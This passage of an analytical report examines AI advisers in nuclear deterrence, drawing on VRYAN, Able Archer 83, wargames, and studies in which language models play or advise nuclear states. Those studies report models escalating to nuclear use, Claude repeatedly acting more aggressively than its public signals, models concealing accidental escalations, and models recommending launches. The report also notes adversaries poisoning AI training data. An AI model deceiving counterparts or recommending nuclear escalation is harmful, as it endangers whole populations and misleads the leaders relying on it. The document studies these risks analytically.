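Governments also change their minds, and their successors may disagree with them. The Biden administration sought support from other countries for a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. In 2025, Lin did not know whether the Trump administration would continue the effort. He also pointed out that the declaration relied on words such as "responsible" and "appropriate", which each state could interpret for itself. A government could therefore change its practice a great deal without violating the declaration.

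Leaders may also depart from a policy that is precise and current. A rule that they must consult the adviser doesn't oblige them to take its advice. A rival could predict far more from a rule that did, but few leaders would accept one. Schwartz and Horowitz expect leaders to be reluctant even to activate an automated launch system, because of the risk of escalation and the loss of personal control. Leaders therefore have most reason to avoid the policies that would most help a rival predict their actions, and a rival should be suspicious of a government that claims to have adopted one.

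### When a convincing threat undermines reassurance

A more convincing threat can make a rival less confident that the state will leave it alone if it holds back. In the first Estonia study, automation raised the public's estimates of accidental and deliberate nuclear use by about the same amount. In the earlier calculation, equal rises like these strengthened deterrence unless a surprise attack would hurt the rival much more than a punishment would. Schwartz and Horowitz add that fear of an accident might itself persuade the target to back down.

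In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into an American nuclear warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin thinks that an AI system responsible for judging whether an attack was under way would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the same data that sensors would produce in one. If a state's published policy were to launch on such data, the state could follow the policy exactly and still strike a rival that had not attacked. A rival that had read the policy would therefore have reason to fear a mistaken strike, since its safety would depend partly on the other side's sensors and staff.

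Explicit threats also had wider drawbacks. Compared with the vague threat, they led the British public to see Russia as more dangerous, and made people more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to give up nuclear weapons. Automating the threat added little to these reactions, perhaps because they were already strong. Schwartz and Horowitz expect such drawbacks to emerge slowly, while the gain in credibility comes during the crisis. A leader under pressure could easily put that immediate gain ahead of the later harm.

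The MPs did not think automation made accidents significantly more likely, possibly because they expected a government to test such a system thoroughly before using it. An AI adviser should raise even less fear of accidents, because a person decides how to respond to its warnings. But this reassures a rival only if the rival believes that person would question the AI. A policy that described how officers check a warning, and what they do when the adviser and the sensors disagree, would address the fear of accidents more directly than a policy that made the threat itself more precise.

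## Sending signals that an AI adviser will read

How a state checks its warnings also matters to a rival because the rival's own signals pass through the same system. Suppose the state with the adviser is gathering ships near an island that the rival has promised to defend. The rival is now trying to deter and the state is deciding whether to act, which reverses their roles in the earlier calculations.

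### A bomber flight and a private message

To convey a threat, the rival flies two bombers towards the island and turns them back well outside the state's airspace. The same morning, its ambassador privately tells the state that the rival will fight for the island, and adds the assurance that it has no plan to attack and will stop the flights if the ships go home.

The state may collect the two parts of the signal separately. Radar tracks the bombers within minutes, and the track goes straight into the military's data. The message goes into a foreign ministry cable that the military's system may never receive, so the software could have only the threatening half of the signal. Restraint is also hard to detect, because no sensor would record an event if the rival deliberately kept its refuelling aircraft on the ground.

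Next, the software classifies the flight, perhaps as a routine patrol, a show of force or preparation for an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that developers would have to train early-warning software on simulated data, because there is no large record of nuclear attacks. If the simulations included few bomber flights meant only as signals, the software might label this one a rehearsal. Players in the CSIS wargames had a similar worry about surveillance flights.

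A language model may then condense several hundred reports into a page for the leader. The offer to stop the flights is easy to lose because it is one clause in one cable. The leader might read, accurately, that the rival flew bombers near the island and repeated its known position, but never learn of the offer. Human aides leave out such clauses too, but a diplomat who knows the aide can call and ask what went into the summary.

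An AI adviser can summarise a rival's signal well and still recommend a response that defeats its purpose. If the rival offers to calm things down, an adviser instructed to protect the state's forces might propose dispersing its aircraft as a precaution, which would look to the rival like mobilisation.

If each of the four stages independently preserved the meaning 90% of the time, the signal would arrive intact about 66% of the time. The 90% figure is hypothetical, but it illustrates how modest errors add up.

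### The RAND wargame

RAND's exploratory study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) used a wargame to examine how AI and autonomous systems might affect deterrence in conventional crises and wars. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also signaled resolve and commitment by putting the machines on different autonomous settings.

Giving a machine more freedom to act resembles tying one's own hands. But outside a wargame, a rival couldn't see the software setting, so the signal would be only as believable as the announcement until the machines began to behave differently.

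RAND found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, which suggests that the rival was right to send crewed bombers. It also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look to allies like a weaker security commitment, so drones might be less of a disadvantage with allies than with adversaries.

RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the human signals used in deterrence, especially attempts to de-escalate. If so, the ambassador's offer would be the part of the signal most likely to be misread. But RAND made this judgement before today's language models, which handle diplomatic prose far better than the software of 2020 did. It may still hold for systems that classify radar tracks.

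The study's most useful point for a sender is that signals must now be understood at more points. Deterrence used to depend mainly on people in one government understanding people in another. Once a state has an AI adviser, its rival must also understand how the software treats the rival's signals, the software must process those signals correctly, and the state's leaders must understand what their software has done. If the rival also has an adviser, there are more such points, including where the two systems interact.

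This was one wargame involving systems that could act on their own. An AI adviser's speed should be less dangerous as long as leaders take time to consider its recommendations, but the finding about speed would still apply to leaders who approve them as fast as they arrive.

### VRYAN

The best historical case of a government using a computer to help it understand a rival is VRYAN, the Soviet program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. The main account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the U.S. President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. The report stayed secret until October 2015, when the National Security Archive (2015), a private research group, published it.

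The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s. Its name was an acronym for "Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack". KGB officials reportedly told the Politburo that they could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model. It began operating in 1979, and about 200 employees kept its 40,000 weighted data elements up to date. The developers reportedly chose military, economic and political factors that they thought had been decisive in the Second World War.

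The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated Soviet power against it:

- At 70, the Soviet Union would have a desirable margin.
- At 60, it would be safe from an American first strike.
- At 40, it would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security.

By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

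VRYAN measured relative strength. KGB analysts drew conclusions about American intentions from it because they had already assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The score may have been reasonable. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. But an assurance can do little to change a measure of relative power, so the score would probably have stayed at 45 even if an American president had sincerely promised never to strike first.

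The KGB also used the name VRYAN for an intelligence-gathering campaign that began in 1981. KGB offices abroad had to look for signs of a coming attack, including movements of money and gold on Wall Street and movements of expensive jewellery and paintings. From February 1983, offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new.

None of the political officers working on VRYAN in London believed that an attack was close. Two of them complained that Moscow was mistaken, and thought their own office might be partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy the demand. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who later defected to Britain, said that the reporting reinforced fears in Moscow. A system can end up with selective data in this way even if nobody forges anything. It is unclear how much of the material entered the computer and how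 much reached the KGB's chiefs only on paper.

### Able Archer 83

In its instructions of February 1983, the KGB described NATO's nuclear consultations as probably one stage of immediate preparation for an attack. It estimated that seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary decision and the strike. From 7 to 11 November that year, NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.

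Parts of the exercise were new that year. In earlier versions the imaginary forces were on general alert throughout, but this time messages moved them from normal readiness through each phase of alert. NATO also tested new release procedures, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. An officer following the KGB's instructions would have seen much of what he was supposed to look for.

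The Soviets had never responded to this exercise in this way before. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert. From 4 to 10 November the Soviets suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The alert seems to have ended by 11 November.

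Washington understood very little of this at the time:

| Date | What American officials knew or concluded |
|---|---|
| November 1983 | They detected higher readiness in some Soviet air divisions, but learned how far the alert had gone only two weeks after the exercise. |
| May 1984 | A national intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and treated the talk of war mainly as propaganda. |
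| June 1984 | William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent President Reagan a list of unusual Soviet preparations. Reagan called them "really scary". |
| August 1984 | A second estimate repeated the conclusion of the first in almost identical language. |
| October 1985 | Gordievsky's account began to circulate among a restricted group. |
| Spring 1987 | They learned about the VRYAN computer model. |
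| 1988 | An estimate accepted that the collection campaign reflected concern at a high political level, but this appeared in a closely held annex. |

The United States therefore did not know during the crisis that the computer model existed, and could not have designed its signals or exercises with the model in mind. Announcing the exercise did not help, because the KGB already suspected that an attack would start under cover of an exercise.

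Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, recommended against raising American readiness in response to the Soviet alert. The Board called this "fortuitous, if ill-informed". If he had recommended raising it, KGB officers would have had another genuine indicator to report.

How frightened the Soviet leaders were is still in dispute. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* reads the Board's report as a damning account of American ignorance when the world was on the edge of nuclear war. American analysts argued in December 1987 that some Soviet leaders had become more worried, but that the top leaders on the whole did not seriously expect a surprise attack in peacetime. A year later they added that Moscow had not taken certain precautions that such a fear should have prompted. The Board thought the fear was genuine but admitted its depth was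 hard to judge, and American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war. The National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare* (2013), a collection of primary sources, suggests there was both bluster and real worry.

The role of the VRYAN computer is even less certain. The Board could not tell how far it drove the Politburo's thinking, and found no evidence that military plans depended on it. The Board suspected that a supposedly scientific score appealed to leaders who had almost all trained as engineers. VRYAN is therefore weak evidence that a machine nearly caused a war, and better evidence that a routine exercise can look like an attack to people who are collecting indicators on a false premise.

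### Trusting a prediction too much

VRYAN's users were too alarmed, but a state could also become too calm if its leaders believed that an AI system had already predicted what the rival would do. Patrick Cronin, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, worries that defence planners in Beijing or Pyongyang might trust software to predict what Washington will do. They might then discount American words, and even costly American actions, and mistake a true warning for a bluff.

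Suppose a government that would fight for the island issues a warning 90% of the time, and a government that wouldn't fight issues the same warning 30% of the time as a bluff. A state that initially puts the chance of a fight at 50% should raise its estimate to 75% after the warning. In the earlier example, an estimate of 43% was enough to deter.

| Estimate before the warning | Estimate after the warning | Deterred at 43%? |
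|---|---|---|
| 50%, with no AI prediction | 75% | Yes |
| 10%, because the AI system predicts that the rival will back down | 25% | No |
| 30%, if the state allows for the system's overconfidence | 56% | Yes |

If an AI adviser correctly estimates a 10% chance that a rival will carry out its threat, the state is right to discount the warning. The danger is that the adviser reports 10% when its track record supports an estimate no lower than 30%. Few such track records exist, because crises between the same two governments are rare.

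Cronin accepts that AI could instead strengthen deterrence if an accurate system gave leaders a truer picture of the danger. He says the effect depends on the data. His evidence that rivals are moving toward such systems is limited to early experiments. Chinese military researchers wrote in December 2023 about testing commercial language models, and an outside researcher found signs that North Korea had used machine learning to simulate artillery fire. Neither example shows a leader dismissing a warning because of software.

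There is firmer evidence that people can trust a military system too much. Horowitz and colleagues describe how American operators of the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft at the start of the Iraq War in 2003. They made the final decision to fire both times, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". A president has more time and more advisers than a weapon crew, but may find it just as hard to question a prediction that supports their plans.

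Leaders can also quickly lose trust in an AI adviser. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing each make mistakes. Leaders who had just seen their AI adviser make a mistake might ignore it even when it read the rival's next signal correctly.

Analysts can be overconfident without AI. In their 1984 estimates, American analysts made categorical claims about what Soviet leaders believed, while acknowledging that they had inadequate information about those leaders. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American nuclear strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. The Board recommended that analysts set out each plausible interpretation with a rough probability and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. An AI adviser could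 write its summaries in the same form, which would make it harder for a leader to mistake a single confident prediction for fact.

### Feeding the system false material

If software influences how a state interprets its rival's actions, the rival may be tempted to manipulate the software. According to RAND, many experts at its workshops thought an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI system by hacking it, corrupting its training data or manipulating its inputs. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes their concern that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received wrong information.

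Deception of this kind has serious drawbacks for a rival that wants to deter. The rival can't easily control what the software concludes, and material that makes it look stronger may also make it look ready to attack. Something similar may have happened before 1983. The FBI told the Board that in some double-agent operations, American agencies had supplied material that could be read as implying an intention to strike first. The officers meant to deceive Soviet intelligence but may have given it evidence for the fear behind VRYAN.

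A state that finds false material in its data, or expects to, also has reason to doubt genuine signals. The rival's real warnings and assurances would then be less convincing when it most needed them. Third parties could also plant false material, so the state may suspect even a rival that never interferes.

### Choosing a signal

Costly, easily seen actions are the most likely to end up in the data a state collects. A deployment of ships or aircraft enters that data without anyone having to forward a cable. In June 1984, Casey argued that some Soviet measures, such as keeping the army away from the harvest, were too expensive to be mere bluster. The August estimate still explained most of the unusual activity as long-planned or routine, so the other side may miss the meaning of even a costly action.

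Costly displays of resolve also tend to look like preparations for an attack. Bombers near the island may convince the state that the rival would fight, but also make it fear a surprise strike. The rival could reduce that fear by choosing a step that helps it defend but not attack, such as putting short-range anti-ship missiles on the island. Deploying missiles is less dramatic than a bomber flight, takes longer, and is harder to reverse once the ships have gone home.

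Sending the same message through several channels protects against any one of them losing its meaning. If each channel has a 66% chance of preserving the meaning, and their errors are unrelated, two channels give an 88% chance that at least one version arrives intact. But both versions may end up in the same AI system, which could make the same error twice. Different wording might also lead the system to report a contradiction, so the rival should state the condition identically everywhere, for example that the flights stop if the ships go home. A public version makes the assurance easier to find but can make it harder for the state's leaders to accept, because they would be seen to yield to a threat.

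Direct contact between people can bypass the AI adviser. Cronin recommends stronger military-to-military channels with China, and attempts to open them with North Korea, Russia and Iran. A conversation lets the rival explain the condition and answer questions about it, but only if the right person is available and listening. In early 1984, Reagan sent a personal emissary to Moscow with a message for the new Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, and the Kremlin rebuffed him.

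A warning can also fail after reaching a person. McFarlane wondered why, if the war scare was real, the Soviets had not raised it through diplomatic channels in Washington. But in June 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had warned Averell Harriman, whom Khrushchev had threatened in 1959, that the two countries were approaching a "dangerous 'red line'" of war through miscalculation. The National Security Archive (2013) published Harriman's notes of the conversation. An AI adviser adds a further risk, because the leader may ask it afterwards whether the envoy was sincere.

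The rival should check how the state understood its message. The simplest way is to ask an official to restate it, including any conditions. For example, if the message combined a bomber deployment with an offer and the official mentions only the bombers, the rival knows to repeat the offer. But the official may have reasons to pretend not to understand, and an accurate answer from the foreign ministry doesn't show what the AI adviser's summary for the leader included.

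Before sending the message, the rival could also run a draft through several commercial language models and see whether their summaries keep the condition. This would be an easy way to catch clumsy wording, though it would reveal less about how the military version of a model would summarize the message. The rival would have to use open-weight models, because pasting a sensitive message into a foreign company's service could reveal it before it is delivered.

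After sending the signal, the rival can compare its own moves with the state's reactions. Many American officials told the Board that in 1983 they could not match secret American military activity with possible Soviet responses. A shared log would have helped, as would a list, written beforehand, of the other side's likely actions if it mistook the exercise for an attack. But the comparison can take too long. American intelligence needed two weeks to learn the extent of the Soviet alert, while the KGB thought that NATO could go from a preliminary decision to a strike in ten days.

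## When both sides rely on AI advisers

In 1983 American officials did not try to predict what VRYAN would report, because they did not know the program existed. If both sides have AI advisers and know it, each adviser has to forecast a decision that the other adviser helps to make. That decision depends on what the other adviser forecasts about the first adviser's state.

### How one leader's hunch can change both forecasts

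Suppose states A and B dispute an island. Each morning both leaders decide whether to raise their forces' alert level, without seeing the other's decision. Without an adviser, each would raise it on 30% of days. Each adviser has a weight of 0.3, and it recommends raising the alert level whenever it estimates more than a 40% chance that the other side will do so.

B raises its alert with probability 0.21 if its adviser recommends holding back and 0.51 if its adviser recommends an alert. A's adviser should therefore recommend an alert only if B's adviser is doing the same, and the same is true for B's adviser. With the same leaders, forces and island, both advisers can recommend restraint or both can recommend alerts, and in either case each has forecast the other correctly.

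Say each adviser starts out treating the two patterns as equally likely. Its forecast is then 36%, so both recommend holding back. The crisis could still develop as follows:

1. A's leader raises the alert on a hunch, against the adviser's recommendation.
2. B's adviser registers the alert but has no access to the advice behind it. Because an alert is more likely when A's adviser recommends one, B's adviser now puts the chance that it did at 71%. Its forecast of another alert by A rises to 42%, and it recommends that B raise its own.
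3. A's adviser has a record that its leader acted alone, but it has to forecast how B's adviser will interpret the alert. If it does this correctly, it puts the chance that B will raise its alert at 51% and recommends that A do so again.
4. B's forecast of 42% is now too low, because A's true figure has also risen to 51%.

Each state's chance of raising its alert has risen from 21% to 51% because of a decision that neither adviser recommended. The chance that both do so on the same morning has risen from about 4% to 26%. A could tell B that its adviser had recommended holding back, but a government preparing an attack would say the same. These advisers can't read each other, so they can't check the claim as the programs in Tennenholtz's game could.

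The difficulty disappears if one leader relies less on its AI adviser. If B's adviser weight were below one-seventh, B would raise its alert less than 40% of the time whatever its adviser recommended. A's adviser would then always recommend holding back, and B's adviser would predict this and do the same. This works only if both advisers have a good estimate of B's adviser weight, which is one of the hardest things for an outsider to find out.

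### Payne's simulated crises

The closest experiment on this kind of mutual forecasting had no human players. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a feared first strike.

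On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at once. According to Payne's detailed description of a turn, neither model saw the other's signal until both had committed to their choices, so a signal could build or damage a reputation but could not deter the opponent's move that turn.

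The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gave each option a value but showed the models only the descriptions. Complete surrender was worth −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, and a full-scale conventional assault 80. A limited nuclear strike was worth 450, and an attack on the enemy's capital and cities, the highest option, 1,000. Whichever side chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game.

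| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions within 50 points of the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Forecasts within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average bias in forecasts | Almost none | Too low by 43 | Too high by 55 |
| Games with a move at 450 or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games with a move at 850 or above | 64% | 36% | 29% |
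| Games reaching 1,000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The 50-point margin is wide at the bottom of the ladder. Large military exercises have a value of 40, so a model that announced exercises and then launched a full-scale assault would count as having done what it signalled. Among the nuclear options, which are mostly 75 or more points apart, the margin allows almost no difference between signal and action.

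Claude's signals were also much less reliable for actions above 200, which its average does not show. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the action was below 200. Between 200 and 500, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, as were 60% of those above 500. Opponents received a record of the last five turns, but Payne found that they did not adapt.

Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. It made a move at 450 or above in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with deadlines.

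One of Claude's defeats shows how a model with a good forecasting record can still misjudge its rival. On turn 11 of 12, Claude was 3.98 points ahead. In its written assessment, it took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and it predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities, and won. A government that had tested its rival's model only in crises without deadlines could make the same error. However, several of the deadline scenarios also included a threat to the player's regime or a warning to expect a nuclear attack, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of these other features.

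At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both did in 95% of games. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options below zero, which were concessions, even the one described as symbolic gestures of restraint. The most accommodating choice any model made was a return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of all actions.

Opponents rarely de-escalated after nuclear threats, doing so after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in the main text and 14% in an appendix. These figures don't show how often opponents would have de-escalated without a threat, so they are weak evidence about whether threats helped.

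Payne also built accidents into the games. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15% chance of going one to three options further than the model had chosen, and only the model that made the move was told. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, much as B's adviser misinterpreted the hunch of A's leader.

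Press reports of the study can differ from the paper. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that models launched nuclear strikes in 95% of the crises. Payne does report tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but he counts any game in which either side reached 450 or above even once, and two of the options in that range are only threats. Computer Weekly also gives GPT-5.2's rate of tactical use as 79%, which was Gemini's rate. GPT-5.2's was 64%. The article reports that GPT-5.2 escalated to all-out nuclear war in 14% of games. That was two games, and in both the accident rule raised a lower choice to 1,000. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war, and it did so once.

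### Players and advisers

Payne's models played leaders, whereas a person decides whether to follow an adviser's recommendation. His figures therefore don't estimate how often two governments with AI advisers would use nuclear weapons. At most, they indicate what kind of advice the leaders might receive and how well one system might forecast another.

The rules of the game may also explain some of the behaviour. The models gained territory by choosing a higher option than their opponent and lost it by conceding, and they had no voters, casualties or children to think about. Their refusal to concede is therefore less surprising than it would be from a real government. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, the researcher Leo Keay argues that the King's College work gives limited insight into real escalation because its scenarios are abstract. He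 ran hundreds of simulations of more concrete wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use tended to come when a side was about to lose the conventional war and was usually limited, and most wars ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Keay gives no figures for these patterns, so it is hard to judge how far they contradict Payne's findings.

Payne's results agree with a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which five language models played nations in a simulated crisis. In each run, the same model played all eight nations. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days, and that all five were prone to sudden escalation with no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that violent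 actions were still rarer than peaceful ones and that nuclear actions were outliers. Payne's study used newer models and different rules, so it supports the general finding but is not a replication.

Two studies from August 2026 are closer to the adviser's role because they asked models to recommend an action to a government. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios in which the decision-maker was a real country. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model, and using them in under 2%. A share of responses tends to be lower than a share of games, which Payne reported, because a game is counted if a model crosses the line on any one of its many turns.

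Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed nation against an opponent that could not retaliate. Five of the models recommended a launch in most runs of every scenario, including one where the nation was already winning comfortably. But Touchent presented the task as a board game in which a launch guaranteed victory, so the results show what models recommend when they are given no reason for restraint.

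All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It held back and lost in Payne's open-ended games, but recommended a launch in at least 93% of Touchent's runs. Jensen and colleagues found it more restrained than several other models. An analyst who had read only one of these studies would be confident, and probably wrong, about what GPT-5.2 would advise in a real crisis.

No published experiment seems to have had human leaders on both sides take advice from language models. The closest is a 2024 wargame about Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, in which leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. If real leaders did the same, a crisis would probably escalate more slowly than Payne's games did. Each side would also find the crisis harder to forecast, because its adviser would have to predict which recommendations the other leader would question.

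### The same model on both sides

If both governments use the same model or closely related ones, each can ask its own model what advice the other is likely to get. They also have some reason to expect the two models to interpret signals similarly. If a model tends to treat a recall of ambassadors as a mild signal, it will probably do so in both capitals.

Randomness in a model's answers limits how well a government can predict a rival's advice by questioning its own copy of the same model. Suppose the model recommends an alert in 70% of runs. A government that asks its copy once and assumes that its rival got the same answer will be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If it asks a hundred times and assumes that its rival got the more common answer, it will be right 70% of the time, and asking more won't improve on that. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times.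 On average, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, with individual models ranging from 25% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 72% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Two governments would also ask different questions. In the same study, models recommended nuclear options in an average of 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. The difference may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Even so, a government that asked for advice for itself would be wrong to assume that its rival had received the same advice. To predict that advice, it should ask the model to advise the rival.

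The language a model reasons in can matter even more. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an English prompt about a nation that was already winning. The model recommended a launch in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, 37% when told to reason in Japanese, and 40% when given no instruction about language. One sentence in a hidden prompt could therefore make two copies of the same model differ by more than 50 percentage points in how often they recommend a launch. Touchent tested only English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, and the effect of Japanese appeared in four of his nine models, so it is unclear whether an adviser working in Chinese or Russian would differ from one working in English.

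The main argument against a shared model is that both sides would make the same errors. Suppose a third country holds an exercise near the island, and each adviser has a 10% chance of mistaking it for an attack by the other side. If the two advisers err independently, both will be wrong in 1% of such cases and at least one will be wrong in 19%. If they are identical and receive the same data, both figures are 10%. A shared model is therefore more dangerous if war starts only when both governments are mistaken, and safer if one mistaken government is enough to start it.

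The simulation evidence consists of three games, in each of which one of Payne's models played a copy of itself. Two Claudes reached the nuclear part of the escalation ladder on turn 4, and their game was over by turn 7. Two Geminis reached it on turn 1 and finished on turn 9. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne suggests that the Claudes escalated quickly because each treated the other's threats as credible, which encouraged aggression instead of restraint. One game per model is too few to establish this, but the different outcomes fit the alert example, in which two matching advisers could settle into either restraint or escalation.

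### Different models

Governments with different AI suppliers have more difficulty predicting each other. Jensen and colleagues compared every pair of their eight models, and in the escalation scenarios 27 of the 28 pairs differed by more than chance would explain. Knowing which model the other side uses is therefore very useful, much more so than knowing the developer's nationality. GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which recommended nuclear threats most often, are both Chinese, but so is ERNIE 4.5, which recommended nuclear options least often.

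Different models could also misread each other if each interprets the other by its own habits. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced in one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration," but Claude's written reasoning elsewhere suggests it was deliberate. In two games with deadlines, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings shortly before GPT-5.2 made an extreme nuclear move, although Gemini had noted that its opponent's habit of giving false warnings might conceal a real strike.

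Human leaders misjudge each other in similar ways, and a staff that knew about this weakness could look for it. It could run the same crisis through several models and treat disagreement as a reason to doubt its own adviser's forecast. Each model in Payne's simulation had only its own forecast to go on. Comparing models is less useful if they learned from much the same text.

If the two governments use different models, they are less likely to misinterpret the same event in the same way. If A's adviser misclassifies a military exercise as an attack and B's doesn't, B may respond calmly, which would give A's leader some evidence that the warning was wrong.

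### One side far ahead

If one state's AI adviser is much more capable than the other's, at least that state might find its rival easier to predict. Its adviser could simulate the weaker system, anticipate its mistakes and draft signals that the weaker system would interpret correctly. The state with the weaker adviser might also benefit if its rival wanted to avoid a war.

However, a more capable adviser can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the other leader. In the alert example, B raised its alert on 21% of the days when its software recommended against it. Even if an adviser knew everything about B's software, its best forecast for days with that recommendation would be "no alert", and it would be wrong about one day in five. A better model would help only if it also had better information about that leader.

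The side with the weaker adviser may get forecasts that are confident but wrong, because its adviser may not consider the stronger side's best moves. If its leaders realise this, they may distrust the software and rely on their own judgement, which could make them easier or harder to predict depending on how well the other side knows them. They may also fear that the stronger state will use its advantage, which makes that state's reassurances less convincing. The CSIS games did not test this, because neither group of players knew itself to be far behind.

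A forecasting advantage can also shrink or disappear when the other side changes its behaviour. Claude was the most accurate forecaster in Payne's tournament and won every open-ended game against other models, but it lost this advantage when deadlines changed how GPT-5.2 played. The three models were close in ability, so the tournament is at best a hint about the effects of a large gap. Mattsson and colleagues' games give a more general reason to expect the advantage to shrink, because the attacker in them adapts to a defender it knows to be well advised.

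### Forecasts that confirm each other

Language models can generate detailed stories about what a rival might do next, with maps, timelines and probabilities. Staff who read the same unlikely story every week may begin to treat it as likely. A model may also generate stories of escalation more readily because historians and strategists have written much more about wars and near misses than about crises that faded away. If both sides act on such stories, each side's precautions can appear in the other's data and seem to confirm the story the other already believes.

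Suppose A's system estimates a 20% chance that B is planning an attack, and B then raises its alert. On an ordinary day, B would raise its alert 80% of the time if it were planning an attack and 10% of the time if it weren't, so the estimate rises to 67%. If B raises its alert again, the estimate rises to 94%.

But suppose A had raised its own alert the day before each of these moves. A peaceful B would respond with an alert 80% of the time and a hostile B 90% of the time, so the estimate should rise only to 22% after the first alert and 24% after the second.

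| A's estimate that B is planning an attack | If the system ignores A's own alerts | If the system allows for them |
|---|---|---|
| Before any alert by B | 20% | 20% |
| After B's first alert | 67% | 22% |
| After B's second alert | 94% | 24% |

B's system could make the same mistake about A, leaving both governments nearly certain of an attack that neither had planned. Human analysts can make this mistake too, but a system that updates its figures every hour could raise its estimate of an attack's likelihood to 94% before anyone asked where the evidence came from.

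The system can avoid the error if it has a complete record of its own side's moves. It may not have one, because governments keep some of their operations secret from their own analysts, as Washington did in 1983. An adviser that works only from intelligence on the rival would lack the same information, and using a more capable model would not fix that.

So far these loops between AI forecasts exist only in theory and in fictional scenarios. If one occurred, a leader could use the same software to interrupt it, by asking for the most innocent explanation of the rival's alert or for an estimate that excludes everything the rival did in response to the leader's own moves. Leaders might not think to ask for either during a crisis.

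### Speed and the flash crash

People who worry about interacting AI systems often cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered much of the loss within half an hour. A joint report by the two federal market regulators traced the start to a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

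High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them with one another. They traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, but their holdings grew by only about 200. The rise in volume made the selling program sell faster, although there were few real buyers. Prices stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds.

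The crash shows that programs can push each other to an outcome nobody intended, even when each one follows its instructions. The selling program's mistake also resembles the forecasting error above, because it treated activity that its own sales had helped cause as independent evidence about the market.

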